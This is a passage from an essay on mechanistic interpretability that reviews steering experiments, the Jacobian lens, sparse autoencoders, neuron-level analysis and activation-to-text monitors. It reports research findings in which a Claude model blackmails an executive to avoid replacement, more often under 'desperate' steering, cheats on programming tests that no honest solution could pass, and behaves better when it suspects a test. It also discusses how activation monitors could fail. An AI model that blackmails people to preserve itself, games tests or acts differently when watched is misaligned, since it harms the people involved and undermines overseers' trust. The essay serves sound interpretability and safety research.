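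### Desperation, calm and blackmail

Sofroniew and colleagues used steering to study conduct as well as preferences. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 plays an email assistant who learns that a new system will soon replace it, and that the executive in charge is having an affair. The researchers used an early version of the model, because the final one too often recognised the test. Without steering, it blackmailed the executive in 22% of trials. They then added or subtracted an emotion direction at 5% of the typical length of an activation vector:

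| Direction | Blackmail when added | Blackmail when subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| Desperate | 72% | 0% |
| Calm | 0% | 66% |

They also gave the model seven programming tasks whose tests no honest solution could pass. The rate of cheating rose from about 5% when they subtracted the "desperate" direction to about 70% when they added it, at twice the strength used in the table. In one example, the steered model cheated without writing anything that sounded desperate. This is evidence against the possibility that steering works only by making the model write desperate words, which then influence what it writes next.

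Some evidence suggests that steering imitates what a direction normally does. In the experiment on preferences, Sofroniew and colleagues steered with 35 emotion directions. Directions whose readings had correlated with liking an activity raised its rating, and those whose readings had correlated with disliking it lowered the rating. The stronger the original correlation, the larger the effect of steering tended to be (the two were correlated at 0.85). We would have no reason to expect this match if steering only disrupted the model.

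### How the Jacobian lens works

Sofroniew and colleagues began with an emotion and looked for its direction. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, began with the words a model can produce. Their method, the Jacobian lens, finds a direction for every token in the vocabulary at every layer. It works like this:

1. Take the activation vector *h* at some layer and some position in the text. Changing one of its numbers very slightly will slightly change the final layer's activations *h*′, both at that position and at later ones.
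2. Work out how much each number in *h*′ changes for each unit of change in each number in *h*. The resulting table of slopes, ∂*h*′/∂*h*, is called a Jacobian.
3. Average these tables over many positions and a thousand passages of text:

*J* = E[∂*h*′/∂*h*].

4. Multiply *Jh* by *W*, the matrix the model itself uses to turn its final activations into a score for each token. With some rescaling, written "norm", and a last step called softmax that turns scores into probabilities, the whole lens is

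lens(*h*) = softmax(*W* norm(*Jh*)).

Each row of the matrix *WJ* is the direction for one token. The token's score depends roughly on how far *h* extends along that direction, so researchers can read the lens's output as a ranked list of words.

The averaging is important because it lets the lens connect a direction with a word even in passages where the model isn't going to say that word. Suppose strengthening some direction raises the score for "spider" by 4 in a passage where the question is about the animal's name, and by 0 in three passages where the question is about something else. The average slope is 1, so the lens connects the direction with "spider" in all four passages.

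The lens only has directions for single tokens, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. It might list "spider", "legs" and "eight" without showing how the model relates them. In roughly the first third of the layers, the lists are mostly noise.

In the middle layers, typically about 25 of these directions are active at once, and together they account for less than a tenth of the variation in the activations. Gurnee and colleagues use the term "J-space" for the set of activations that can be formed by combining a few of these directions. They compare it to the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists think the brain has, a small store of information that many processes can use.

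### One swap and several answers

A list of words doesn't show that the model uses any of them. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a shorter account of the same research, raises the possibility that the J-space is like a scoreboard, which follows a game without affecting it. Changing a scoreboard wouldn't change the game, so the researchers tested whether changing the J-space changes the model's answer.

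The researchers swapped two concepts, such as "spider" and "ant", in the model's activations. They measured how far the activations extended along each concept's direction, exchanged the two amounts, and left the rest alone. If the directions are at right angles and the amounts are 5 and 1, they become 1 and 5. The prompt asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has. "Spider" appeared in the lens but not in the prompt or the answer, and after the swap the model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

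On 50 prompts that needed an unspoken step, such swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swaps of the intermediate concept, such as "spider", took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swaps of the answer, such as "8". This is evidence against the possibility that the "spider" direction includes a bit of "8" and so changes the answer directly, because both kinds of swap should then start to work at about the same depth.

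The researchers also found directions for the intermediate concepts without using the lens, by averaging activations over prompts that implied the same concept in different ways. They split each direction into a part inside the J-space, which held only about 10–15% of its variation, and a part outside it. Swapping the part inside changed the answer in 61% of 90 prompts, and swapping the part outside changed it in 28%. When they stopped the outside swap from affecting the J-space, it changed the answer in only 6%. Most of what a probe could use to recognise the concept therefore made little difference to this kind of reasoning.

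A single swap can also change several answers. After the researchers replaced "France" with "China", the model gave Beijing as the capital, Chinese as the language and Asia as the continent. Anthropic argues that if the model had kept a separate copy of the country for each question, the swap would have changed at most one answer. This is close to what Davies wanted from a causal common factor, since one state contributes to many answers and all of them change when it is changed.

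The full results are more mixed. Gurnee and colleagues tried sixteen kinds of question about countries, months, animals and number words. The swap produced the right new answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled its strength. It worked best for countries and badly for number words, whose directions were only weakly active before the swap. This may be part of the reason, since exchanging two small amounts doesn't change much. The model may also handle small numbers in some other way, or the lens may have the wrong directions for them.

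### What suppression removes and spares

If the J-space directions simply had a strong influence on the model, changing them should affect everything it does. Gurnee and colleagues tested this with passages whose language was obvious but never named. For a Spanish passage, they replaced the "Spanish" direction with the "French" one while the model read the question.

| Task | Normal answer | Answer after the swap |
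|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage switches language partway (a French sentence has been inserted) | Yes | Yes |

They found the same pattern across eight passages. The language's name appeared in the lens about equally often whatever the task, so someone relying on the readings alone would have wrongly expected the model to use it every time. Harding's criterion of use therefore has to apply to a state in a particular task.

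Another experiment examined how a model wraps text at the correct column, which requires it to track the number of characters in a line. When the model was only continuing a passage, no numbers appeared in the lens, and a swap that turned forties into sixties didn't move the line break. Numbers did appear when the model had to report the line's length, and the same swap changed its answer from 46 to 65. The model evidently has more than one state that carries the count, and uses different ones for different purposes.

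The researchers also tried suppressing the J-space as a whole by removing the ten most active directions at each position across a range of layers, except those for words the model was about to produce. Even the most severe version hardly affected performance on multiple-choice questions, sentiment judgements, or finding answers in a passage. But performance on two-step reasoning fell almost to zero, and the model's translations, summaries and sonnets became worse than those of an unmodified Haiku 4.5. Performance on arithmetic word problems fell much less if the model could write out its working.

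This is weaker evidence than the Spanish experiment, since almost any damage will affect hard tasks before easy ones. The researchers did compare their intervention with removing random directions. But the Spanish experiment tested different uses of a single fact, and the same swap affected some uses and not others.

### A cause or a readiness to speak

The lens identifies a state by what it would lead the model to output, on average, across many situations. This sounds like the kind of tendency Ryle meant when he discussed brittle glass. However, the lens finds these tendencies by measuring how small changes to a particular internal state affect the output. The disposition therefore belongs to an identifiable state that has effects, which is how Evans thought of a speaker's knowledge of a word.

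So, as Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge, the definition of the lens leads us to expect J-space directions to have some effect on what the model reports. In one experiment, the model silently chose a sport, and swapping the "soccer" direction for the "rugby" direction made it say it had chosen rugby. The result about legs is more interesting because the definition doesn't imply that a state that makes the model more likely to say "spider" will also help to determine a number.

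The best evidence that these states are more than tendencies to say a word comes from a test described by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The model reads a passage that mentions croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower, and must either name the country or name a different one. Removing the "France" direction in the later layers made the model less likely to say "France" in both tasks. Removing it in the earlier layers hardly affected naming the country, but the model failed to avoid "France" about five times as often. The lens had picked out this state because it promotes the word "France", but in the earlier layers the state also helped the model avoid saying it.

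A training experiment also connects the two ideas. Gurnee and colleagues trained Haiku 4.5 to explain relevant ethical principles whenever someone interrupted a task and asked it to reflect, but they didn't train it on how to do the tasks. In a test where an agent had invented a software bug and the model had to report on its progress, the average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07, even though nobody asked the model to reflect. When the researchers removed the directions for 176 words connected with ethics and reflection, the score rose to 0.22. The same removal made no difference to the original model. The training therefore changed how the model behaved without being asked to reflect, apparently through the same states it would use to explain the principles if asked.

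The result is therefore both dispositional and causal, but the two parts need different evidence. The slopes establish the disposition to speak. The researchers had to use swaps and removals on particular tasks to determine whether the state also takes part in reasoning.

### What the commentators made of it

The invited commentaries discuss consciousness at length, but they are also relevant to whether the lens has found real units inside the model. Dehaene and Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop the workspace theory, write that swapping contents like this "remains a dream for neuroscientists". They also point out that, under their theory, certain neurons in the brain should specialise in workspace activity, whereas the J-space consists of directions through ordinary units that also carry other information.

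They asked whether its contents switch on all at once or by degrees. In response, Gurnee and colleagues gave the model inputs that mixed two countries in varying proportions. In the early layers, the activations followed the proportions fairly smoothly. From about 38% of the way through the network, they were usually close to the pattern for one country or the other, with a sharp switch between them. This measurement, which didn't use the lens, suggests that the network itself sorts its states into kinds. The existence of infinitely many possible directions in activation space doesn't guarantee such sorting.

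Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, who study whether AI systems could be conscious, accept that some representations are especially available for report and reasoning, but they are less sure that these belong to a single system. The states might have little in common except a connection with future words, and some might be used for arithmetic and others for creative writing. Butlin and colleagues add that a method that selects states for their effects on the output will find influential ones. This helps explain why J-space directions have such wide influence, but not why swapping "Spanish" didn't change the continuation.

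Neel Nanda, who led the study of modular addition and now leads a team at Google DeepMind, was convinced that models have something like a working memory. But when he and two collaborators tried to repeat the experiments on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B, the results were mixed. They found a weak effect on verbal reports and a clearer one in multilingual tasks. The rhyme and arithmetic experiments failed. In the two-step questions, swapping the intermediate concept had an effect, but swapping the answer always worked better.

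Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy. The direction for "Paris" may be roughly the direction for "France" plus one for "capital city". If so, replacing "France" with "China" would move the activations towards "Beijing" without a second step of reasoning. The difference in timing counts against this explanation for Claude, but it remains plausible for Qwen. Nanda also acknowledges that Qwen may be too weak, or that his group may have made mistakes. For now, the strongest evidence that intermediate steps can be swapped comes from Anthropic's own models.

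### Changes the network would never make itself

Researchers can set an activation to values that never occur in normal operation, and the results may reveal little about how the network normally works. When Sofroniew and colleagues added the "angry" direction, blackmail became more common up to a quarter of their maximum strength and then less common. At full strength, the model sometimes revealed the affair to the whole company and so lost its leverage. If they had tested only the strongest setting, they might have concluded that anger prevents blackmail.

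Swapping usually disturbs the activations less than steering does, since it exchanges amounts that are already present. But the combination can still be unnatural, because everything else in the activations still fits a spider. Doubling the swap makes it more effective but also takes the activations further from anything the model would produce on its own. The extra successes are therefore better evidence that the model can be controlled than of how it usually works.

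Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda described a subtler problem in 2023. An intervention can change the output in the expected way through a pathway that is normally dormant. Suppose a layer contains two numbers. The first is 1 for singular subjects and −1 for plural ones, but later layers don't use it. The second would change the verb if it varied, but it is always 0. The activations are then (1, 0) for a singular subject and (−1, 0) for a plural one.

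Now take the diagonal direction *v* = (1, 1)/√2. The two activations extend 1/√2 and −1/√2 along it, so a probe using this direction would be perfect. If we give the plural activation the singular one's value along *v*, we get

(−1, 0) + √2 *v* = (0, 1).

The second value has changed from 0 to 1, and the verb changes with it. The direction we changed combines two values. The first carries information about grammatical number but has no effect on the verb, while the second can affect the verb but never does unless we intervene. The change in the verb therefore doesn't show that we have found the state the network uses for grammatical number.

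This is most likely when researchers search for the direction that best changes the output. The directions discussed here are somewhat safer. An average like the one for "desperate" captures what varies with the concept, which in this example is only the first number, so steering along it would do nothing. The Jacobian lens gives no weight to numbers that later layers don't use, so it would pick out the second number, and reading that number would reveal nothing. Neither method would select the diagonal, but real networks are messier, and a direction can still mix several things.

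Failed interventions can mislead as well. In Qwen, Nanda and his collaborators noticed that Chinese tokens meaning roughly "what does this mean?" appeared in the lens at ambiguous sentences. Steering the model by subtracting these directions at several positions made it more likely to miss a pun. Steering at any single position did nothing, and removing the directions had little effect. A researcher who had tried only these last two interventions would have concluded that the model wasn't using the directions. These results are preliminary, and Nanda warns that it is hard to rule out that the successful steering just broke the model.

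### Applying Hacking's test

Hacking was impressed by physicists who used electrons as tools. Most of the experiments above still only test representations, but at least one uses them as tools to study something else, the causes of good behaviour. Gurnee and colleagues wanted to know whether Sonnet 4.5 behaves well in a blackmail test because it suspects it is being tested. They removed the directions for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "simulation", and blackmail attempts rose from 0 in 180 trials to 13.

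This case is less clear than that of the niobium ball. Removing those directions also reduced how often the model wrote that it was being tested, from 71% of trials to 3%. Nanda points out that this change alone could affect the text that follows, so the experiment may have worked by preventing the model from writing such statements. Still, if experiments like this continue to succeed, an entity realist should accept the directions as real.

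Drayson's objection to Nanay doesn't apply here, because these researchers changed the internal states themselves. Her worry about whether experiments on single cases can identify a type of vehicle is also easier to answer with networks. In the France experiment, the researchers specified one change exactly, applied it to several questions, and predicted a different result for each. That is good evidence that the later layers treat the state as one type of thing.

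Her main objection, about content, does carry over from the monkey experiments. Adding the "desperate" direction changes a list of numbers, and we need a theory to say what those numbers represent. The direction was active while the model planned blackmail, but also while it read the executive's panicked plea for secrecy. Sofroniew and colleagues conclude that it represents whatever emotion is relevant to the text, rather than a lasting mood of the assistant. They base this on when the direction is active. The rise in blackmail from 22% to 72% would fit either interpretation.

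The lens has this problem too, even though its labels come from the model's own vocabulary instead of a researcher's collection of stories. It measures the connection between a state and a word, but the word "spider" is about spiders because of how people use it, and the slopes don't measure that. If someone had replaced every token with an arbitrary number before training, all the slopes and the effects of every swap would be the same. A researcher without the key could discover that exchanging state 412 for state 967 changes output 33 to output 71. The vehicles would be at least as well established as any in a monkey's brain, but the researcher couldn't tell from these effects alone that the states had anything to do with animals or legs.

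## Whether the features found belong to the network or to the method

Researchers have to choose an internal state before they can change it, and the choice depends on their method. The Jacobian lens finds directions that promote particular words, and averaging over stories finds directions for emotions that somebody has already listed. The researchers who replaced Texas with California in Claude 3.5 Haiku instead used a second network, which had learned its own list of features from the model's activations. Nobody specified which features this network should find, but it may still divide up the activations in a way that suits its own design rather than into the units the model uses.

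### How a sparse autoencoder makes its features

The simplest second network of this kind is the sparse autoencoder. Researchers turned to it because single neurons seemed hopeless to interpret. One neuron in an image classifier, for example, responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, in which features are spread over overlapping combinations of neurons. If that is right, researchers have to separate the combinations before studying them.

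A typical autoencoder, like those that Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained for *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, works like this:

1. **Encode.** Take an activation vector *x* and compute a score for every item in a large dictionary. Heap and colleagues used 64 times as many items as *x* has numbers, so a vector of 4,096 numbers needs 262,144 items.
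2. **Keep few.** Keep the 32 highest scores and set the rest to zero. Other versions penalise the sum of the scores instead.
3. **Reconstruct.** Each item *i* has a direction *d*ᵢ. Multiply each direction by its score *f*ᵢ and add up the results, plus a constant vector *b*:

*x̂* = *b* + Σ *f*ᵢ*d*ᵢ.

4. **Train.** Adjust the encoder and the directions to make *x̂* as close as possible to *x* over many millions of tokens.
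5. **Label.** Show another language model some passages in which an item was active, and ask it to describe what they have in common.

None of these steps depends on what the network does with *x* afterwards. Training favours any dictionary that reconstructs the activations accurately from a few items, whether or not the network uses those items. Suppose a network represents a playing card as the sum of a direction for its suit and a direction for its rank. A dictionary of these 17 directions needs two items to reconstruct each card. A dictionary with 52 items, one for each card, needs only one. Both are perfectly accurate, and the larger one is sparser. But if later layers use suit and rank separately, the larger dictionary is a worse description of the network.

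Patrick Leask, Bart Bussmann and colleagues found signs of this in real language models in 2025. When they moved items from a larger dictionary into a smaller one, some improved the reconstruction, so the smaller dictionary had missed something. Others could only replace items already there. They also trained autoencoders on the directions in another autoencoder's dictionary. An item for Einstein broke down into items for "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". They concluded that the method doesn't find a single correct set of basic units, and suggested choosing the dictionary's size to suit the task.

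A realist can accept some of this. "Einstein" and "scientist" might both be real features of the network, just as greyhounds and dogs are both real kinds of animal. The idea of a complete set of features is harder to defend. The largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet had about 34 million items for one middle layer, and Anthropic's researchers thought it was orders of magnitude too small to be complete. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) observe in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* that nobody has said precisely what a complete set would be.

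### Features from networks that have learned nothing

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an fMRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found voxels that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. The analysis hadn't corrected for the number of voxels tested. If researchers test 10,000 voxels and accept any result that chance would produce one time in a thousand, they should expect about ten false positives. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) argue that interpretability research has a similar problem. Probes, sparse autoencoders and even some causal analyses can yield plausible explanations of networks whose weights are random.

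Heap and colleagues tested this for autoencoders, using language models from the Pythia family with between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights. They replaced the weights with random numbers of about the same size and trained autoencoders on the resulting activations. A language model described 100 features from each autoencoder, then used each description to judge whether the tokens marked in a text were the ones on which the feature was active. In the larger models, the scores for random networks were close to those for trained ones. The scores fell almost to chance only in a control where every occurrence of a word entered the network as new random noise.

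Even a random network can have features that people can describe. Heap and colleagues suggest that much of the structure is already in the text. A random network gives a rare word like "serendipitous" a distinctive pattern, which later layers may largely preserve. If a feature is active only on that word, its label is accurate and it carries real information, even though the network hasn't learned anything.

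The scores hide a difference that does come from training. Let *p*ₜ be the share of a feature's total activity that falls on token *t*. Heap and colleagues measured how widely the activity was spread by its entropy,

*H* = −Σ *p*ₜ log₂ *p*ₜ,

which is zero for a feature that responds to one token and three bits for one that responds equally to eight. In the trained networks, entropy rose in the later layers, as we would expect if features there were more abstract. In the random networks it tended to stay low. So the experiment doesn't show that autoencoders invent the features they find in trained networks. It shows that a good average score for labels is no evidence that the features are products of learning.

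Games may be a fairer test, because important ideas such as a knight fork in chess don't each have their own symbol in the input. An earlier study of chess-playing networks found that autoencoders recovered much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. Heap and colleagues recommend making this comparison routinely. Méloux and colleagues propose treating an explanation as a statistical estimate with a margin of error, and testing it against a definite alternative.

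### Labels and what they leave out

Even a feature that comes from training can have the wrong label. Ronge and colleagues tried to reproduce Anthropic's results using open autoencoders for the language model Llama 3.1. They could extract features and steer the model with them, but the effects of steering depended heavily on the layer, the strength and the context, and features with similar themes were hard to tell apart. The work takes its title from a coffee feature that also responds to coffins, so the label "coffee" doesn't cover everything the feature does.

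One problem is that the automated labels describe what activates a feature, not what effects it has. In one Anthropic experiment, researchers set a feature labelled "transit infrastructure" to five times its highest normal value and asked Claude 3 Sonnet for the best way to get to the grocery store down the street. The answer changed from walking to walking across the bridge, which fits the label quite well. Researchers often rely on such results to confirm labels, but steering is fragile. Ronge and colleagues use a stricter working standard, under which a feature matches a concept only if it is reliably active when the concept appears in the input and changing the feature alters the concept's role in the output.

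A label can be wrong about a unit's content even if the unit is a real vehicle in the network. The network may use a unit that responds to both coffee and coffins, perhaps for something to do with spelling. Or the unit may exist only because the autoencoder had spare capacity.

### The return to neurons

A transformer also has units that can be found without training a second network. Each block expands the activations into a longer list of numbers, applies a fixed function to each number separately, and combines the results. Each entry in the longer list is a neuron, which adds a fixed direction to the network's activations, scaled by how active it is.

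The function works on each number separately, so the network's behaviour depends on which axes are used. Suppose the function replaces negative numbers with zero, so that (3, −3) becomes (3, 0). On axes turned by 45 degrees, the same vector has coordinates 0 and about 4.2, which the function would leave unchanged. A network that applied the function along those axes would therefore compute something different. This is a reason to treat neurons, rather than arbitrary directions, as the network's own units, but it doesn't show that each neuron has a job anybody could describe.

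Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, asked how many neurons a model needs for a simple task. Llama 3.1 had to continue phrases like "The parents" with "are" rather than "is". The researchers selected a group of units, called a circuit, and set the activity of all the others to their averages. Let *m* be how much higher the model scores the right verb than the wrong one. The circuit's faithfulness is

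(*m*(circuit) − *m*(none)) / (*m*(whole model) − *m*(none)),

where "none" means that every unit is at its average. If *m* is 5 for the whole model, 1 with every unit at its average and 4.8 for the circuit, the faithfulness is 0.95.

A circuit of about 200 neurons was enough for nearly perfect faithfulness, which makes it as small as a circuit of autoencoder features. Earlier comparisons had favoured autoencoders because researchers measured activity after the network had mixed the neurons' outputs together, which made circuits about a hundred times larger, and because they used a noisier estimate of how much each unit mattered. So some of the evidence against neurons came from the methods used to study them.

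In October 2026, Cammarata made a much bolder claim in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He treats a neuron's positive and negative activity separately, and estimates that about 90% of these halves in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job and about 7% have two related jobs. He doesn't yet understand the remaining 2–4%. He thinks many apparent mixtures arose as a neuron's original job expanded. For example, one neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

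Cammarata helped find the example that persuaded many researchers that superposition occurs. In it, an image classifier seemed to store a car feature among neurons for dogs. He now says they misinterpreted it, because no later neuron reads that combination. He also retrained an improved version of the classifier without adding neurons or new training data. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99–100% of those in the new version's were. If superposition arose simply because a network had too few neurons, this change should not have made the neurons so much easier to interpret.

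In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found that only about 1.7% of a language model's neurons were interpretable, even by its most generous measure. The models and criteria have changed since then, so that figure isn't directly comparable with the 90%. Still, a verdict that can change this much in three years depends a good deal on who is looking and with what tools. Cammarata himself warns that the 90% varies with how one treats weak activity and what counts as one thing.

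In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, his colleagues Tigges, Kowal and others (2026) tested whether descriptions of neurons predict what activates them. They used AI agents to write descriptions for neurons in a newer Qwen model. From a description, a judge model could tell with 95% accuracy whether a passage would activate the neuron, although the comparison was with random text, which makes the task easier. Using the descriptions, the agents also wrote passages that activated neurons more strongly than anything in ten billion tokens of ordinary text. They would be unlikely to manage this if the descriptions were artefacts of labelling. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons have several unrelated functions.

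They also found that the model could do without most of its neurons at any given moment, since switching off the weakest 92.2% of activations in the parts of the network they studied raised the loss by only 2.9%. A reply by inneratom-ai (2026), *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same limit on loss to 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but more of them for each token. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. The reply didn't test Cammarata's estimate, and its results don't contradict it. But even if he is right about single neurons, a researcher who understands every one of them may still struggle to follow how 286,000 work together.

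Anthropic's researchers have also returned to studying individual neurons. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at both what activates each neuron and what it adds to the model's output. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, they report that neurons steer models about as well as methods that need training. Neurons were also better than keyword search at detecting harmful text, though usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

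In one of their examples, a neuron in Llama 3.1 promotes the word "John" both when the text is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. People count the neuron's jobs differently depending on whether they go by what activates it, which gives two unrelated jobs, or by the word it promotes, which gives one. The network determines what the neuron does, but the researcher decides whether to call that one job or two.

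### Whether agreement between methods is enough

Hacking believed in the dense bodies inside cells partly because several kinds of microscope showed the same dots. Interpretability researchers can reason similarly when different methods find similar steps. Anthropic used learned features to find a step from Dallas to Texas in Claude. Arora and colleagues used plain neurons to find a step from a city to its state in Llama, and they could change the model's answer by steering those neurons.

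Agreement between methods is good evidence for a feature only when the methods wouldn't have agreed if the network lacked it. Microscopes that use light, electrons and sound depend on different physical processes, so they are unlikely to share a flaw. Interpretability methods are less independent, since most of them analyse the same activations, treat concepts as directions and use a language model to label the features. Two autoencoders trained on a network with random weights might well both find a feature for "serendipitous", but their agreement would reflect the English text given to the network, because the network itself has learned nothing.

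Both methods agree that these models work out the state first, so the results on cities support that claim. But the results don't establish whether the units of this step are neurons or learned features. Both descriptions might be right, just as a gas has both a temperature and many moving molecules, but then we can't use the agreement to identify one list of units as the network's own.

A better test is whether a description produced by one method predicts the result of an experiment designed with another, and whether such predictions fail when the network's weights are random. Without the comparison to a network with random weights, we can't tell how much agreement the text alone would have produced.

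### Any network, any algorithm

Experiments that change a network's state can also reflect the method, if researchers are free to choose what counts as changing a variable. A standard way to defend the claim that a network carries out a certain algorithm is to match the algorithm's variables with the network's activations. If changing a variable in the algorithm always has the same effect on the output as changing the corresponding activations in the network, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network.

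A clever mapping can make this easy. Suppose a network has to output whether two lights match, meaning that both are on or both are off. Its first layer only copies the input, with 1 for on and −1 for off, and a later layer computes the answer. Someone claims that the first layer has already computed whether the lights match. They map its activations (*a*, *b*) to the product *ab*, which is 1 if the lights match and −1 if they don't. To change this variable from "match" to "no match" without changing *a*, they replace (1, 1) with (1, −1). The network then outputs "no match", as it would if the claim were true.

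The same trick works for every input, so the claim passes the test even though the first layer has computed nothing. The multiplication happens in the researcher's mapping, which works because the layer still contains the whole input and the rest of the network gives the right answers.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under reasonable assumptions, any neural network can be mapped to any algorithm if there is no limit on how complicated the mapping can be. The philosopher Hilary Putnam raised the same problem in 1988. He argued that if we can pair physical states with a program's states however we like, an ordinary object such as a rock runs every program of a certain simple type. Structural theories of content also face this problem, as the macaque example showed.

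Most interpretability researchers avoid the problem by allowing only linear mappings. In the lights example, no linear mapping can extract "match" from the first layer, because no straight line separates (1, 1) and (−1, −1) from (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The restriction also suits how networks work, since a neuron in the next layer can detect a direction in one step.

But the restriction may be too strict. Goodfire, the company where Cammarata works, points to evidence that networks arrange the days of the week and the months of the year in loops, and years in history along curves. An early example was the circle of numbers in modular addition. A single direction can't give a position on a loop, just as knowing how far east a runner is on a circular track doesn't tell us whether the runner is on the north or south side. Some of these structures are surely as good candidates for representations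 as any straight direction.

If a linear mapping predicts the results of 80% of interventions, a slightly curved one 95% and an enormously complicated one 100%, the theorem gives us reason to ignore the last figure, but it doesn't settle how much complexity to allow. Researchers have to choose, as a pragmatist like Cao would expect. Some choices are still better than others. Researchers can require that a mapping compute no more than the next few layers could, work on inputs it wasn't fitted to, and fail on a random network. These requirements would rule out most of the tricks, though several different mappings may still meet them.

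### Networks that arrive at the same similarities

If different networks independently arrived at the same representations, those representations would be less likely to be products of one method or one training run. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, according to which models' internal representations are becoming more alike as the models improve, because they all approximate the same underlying reality.

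We can't compare two networks number by number, since nothing makes the tenth activation in one correspond to the tenth in the other. Researchers instead ask whether the networks treat the same inputs as similar. A common measure of how similar a network *f* finds the inputs *x*ᵢ and *x*ⱼ is

*K*(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ) = *f*(*x*ᵢ) · *f*(*x*ⱼ).

If two networks both represent a dog as similar to a wolf and dissimilar to a lorry, they are aligned on these inputs, even if one learned from pictures and the other from text. Huh and colleagues found that alignment rose as models became larger and did better on standard tests.

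But large networks also have more ways to match by accident. In an extreme case, if a network gives 100 inputs 100 linearly independent activation vectors, we can reproduce any labels, including random ones, with a weighted sum of the activations. *The Concept of Representation in ML* reports that Fabian Gröger and colleagues proved in 2026 that the number of possible spurious correlations grows with scale, and found that much of the alignment disappeared once they controlled for this growth. The remaining alignment suggests a more modest view, which they call "Aristotelian", in which models may converge on local structure that is useful for their tasks.

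Different networks still seem to group some of the same things together. A shared reality could explain this local agreement, but so could similar training data. *The Concept of Representation in ML* also points out a weaker reading of the hypothesis, that models converge only on a statistical model of whatever produces their data.

Even perfect alignment wouldn't show which features are real. If we rotate all of a network's activations, every value of *K* stays the same, because a rotation doesn't change the dot product of two vectors. The measure therefore can't distinguish the neurons' axes from any others. Two networks could have exactly the same similarities between inputs and still share no directions that anyone would call features.

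### Turning activations into text

Some researchers now translate activations directly into English instead of listing features. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) start with two copies of the model being studied. One learns to turn an activation vector into a written description, and the other learns to reconstruct the vector from that description alone. The researchers train the two together and reward them for accurate reconstruction. According to Anthropic's shorter account, the early descriptions were unhelpful and the reconstructions far off, but both improved with training.

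The training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true. In principle, the two copies could develop a private code in which "banana" means that the model suspects a test. This is less likely because they start as copies of a model that already uses English normally. A more likely problem is that a description gets the gist right but adds details that make little difference to the reconstruction. However, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions became more informative during training in three Claude models. For example, the descriptions mentioned a user's occupation when the conversation gave clues to it.

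Anthropic used the tool to test Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. In some cases the descriptions indicated that the model believed it was being tested, although it hadn't said so, and the researchers found support for this using other methods. In another test, AI agents investigated a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned, and agents with the tool did better than those without it.

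These descriptions resemble what Egan calls a gloss, except that they must contain enough information to rebuild the state. They also make finding the right units less urgent, because we can ask whether "the model suspects a test" is true of a state without deciding whether suspicion is one feature, twenty features or a pattern across thousands of neurons. Two different descriptions of the same state could both be true.

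In December 2026, Lindsey explained in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team now gives priority to work that could improve safety within six to eighteen months. The team had long aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. A complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating activations into text is proving tractable. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

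Neither decision shows that networks lack natural units, because a well-conceived project can still be too hard. Lindsey's reasons are largely practical. For instance, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people learn less from reading what it writes. Anthropic already bases some of its monitoring on tools that turn activations into text, but the team doesn't consider these tools reliable enough to be the main defence.

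A monitor can be useful even if its vocabulary doesn't match the network's own units, as long as its reports are true. But a monitor can also produce true reports by guessing from the conversation. A monitor that relied on such guesses would do well in most tests but fail when a model's reasoning departed from what the conversation suggests, which is when people most need a monitor.

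## What a network's states are about

A monitor's report of what a state represents can be true only if the state represents something. Suppose a direction in a language model is active whenever the model reads about Paris, later layers use the information it carries, and changing it changes the model's answers in the expected way. The direction might still represent the city, the word "Paris", or the sort of passage in which that word tends to appear.

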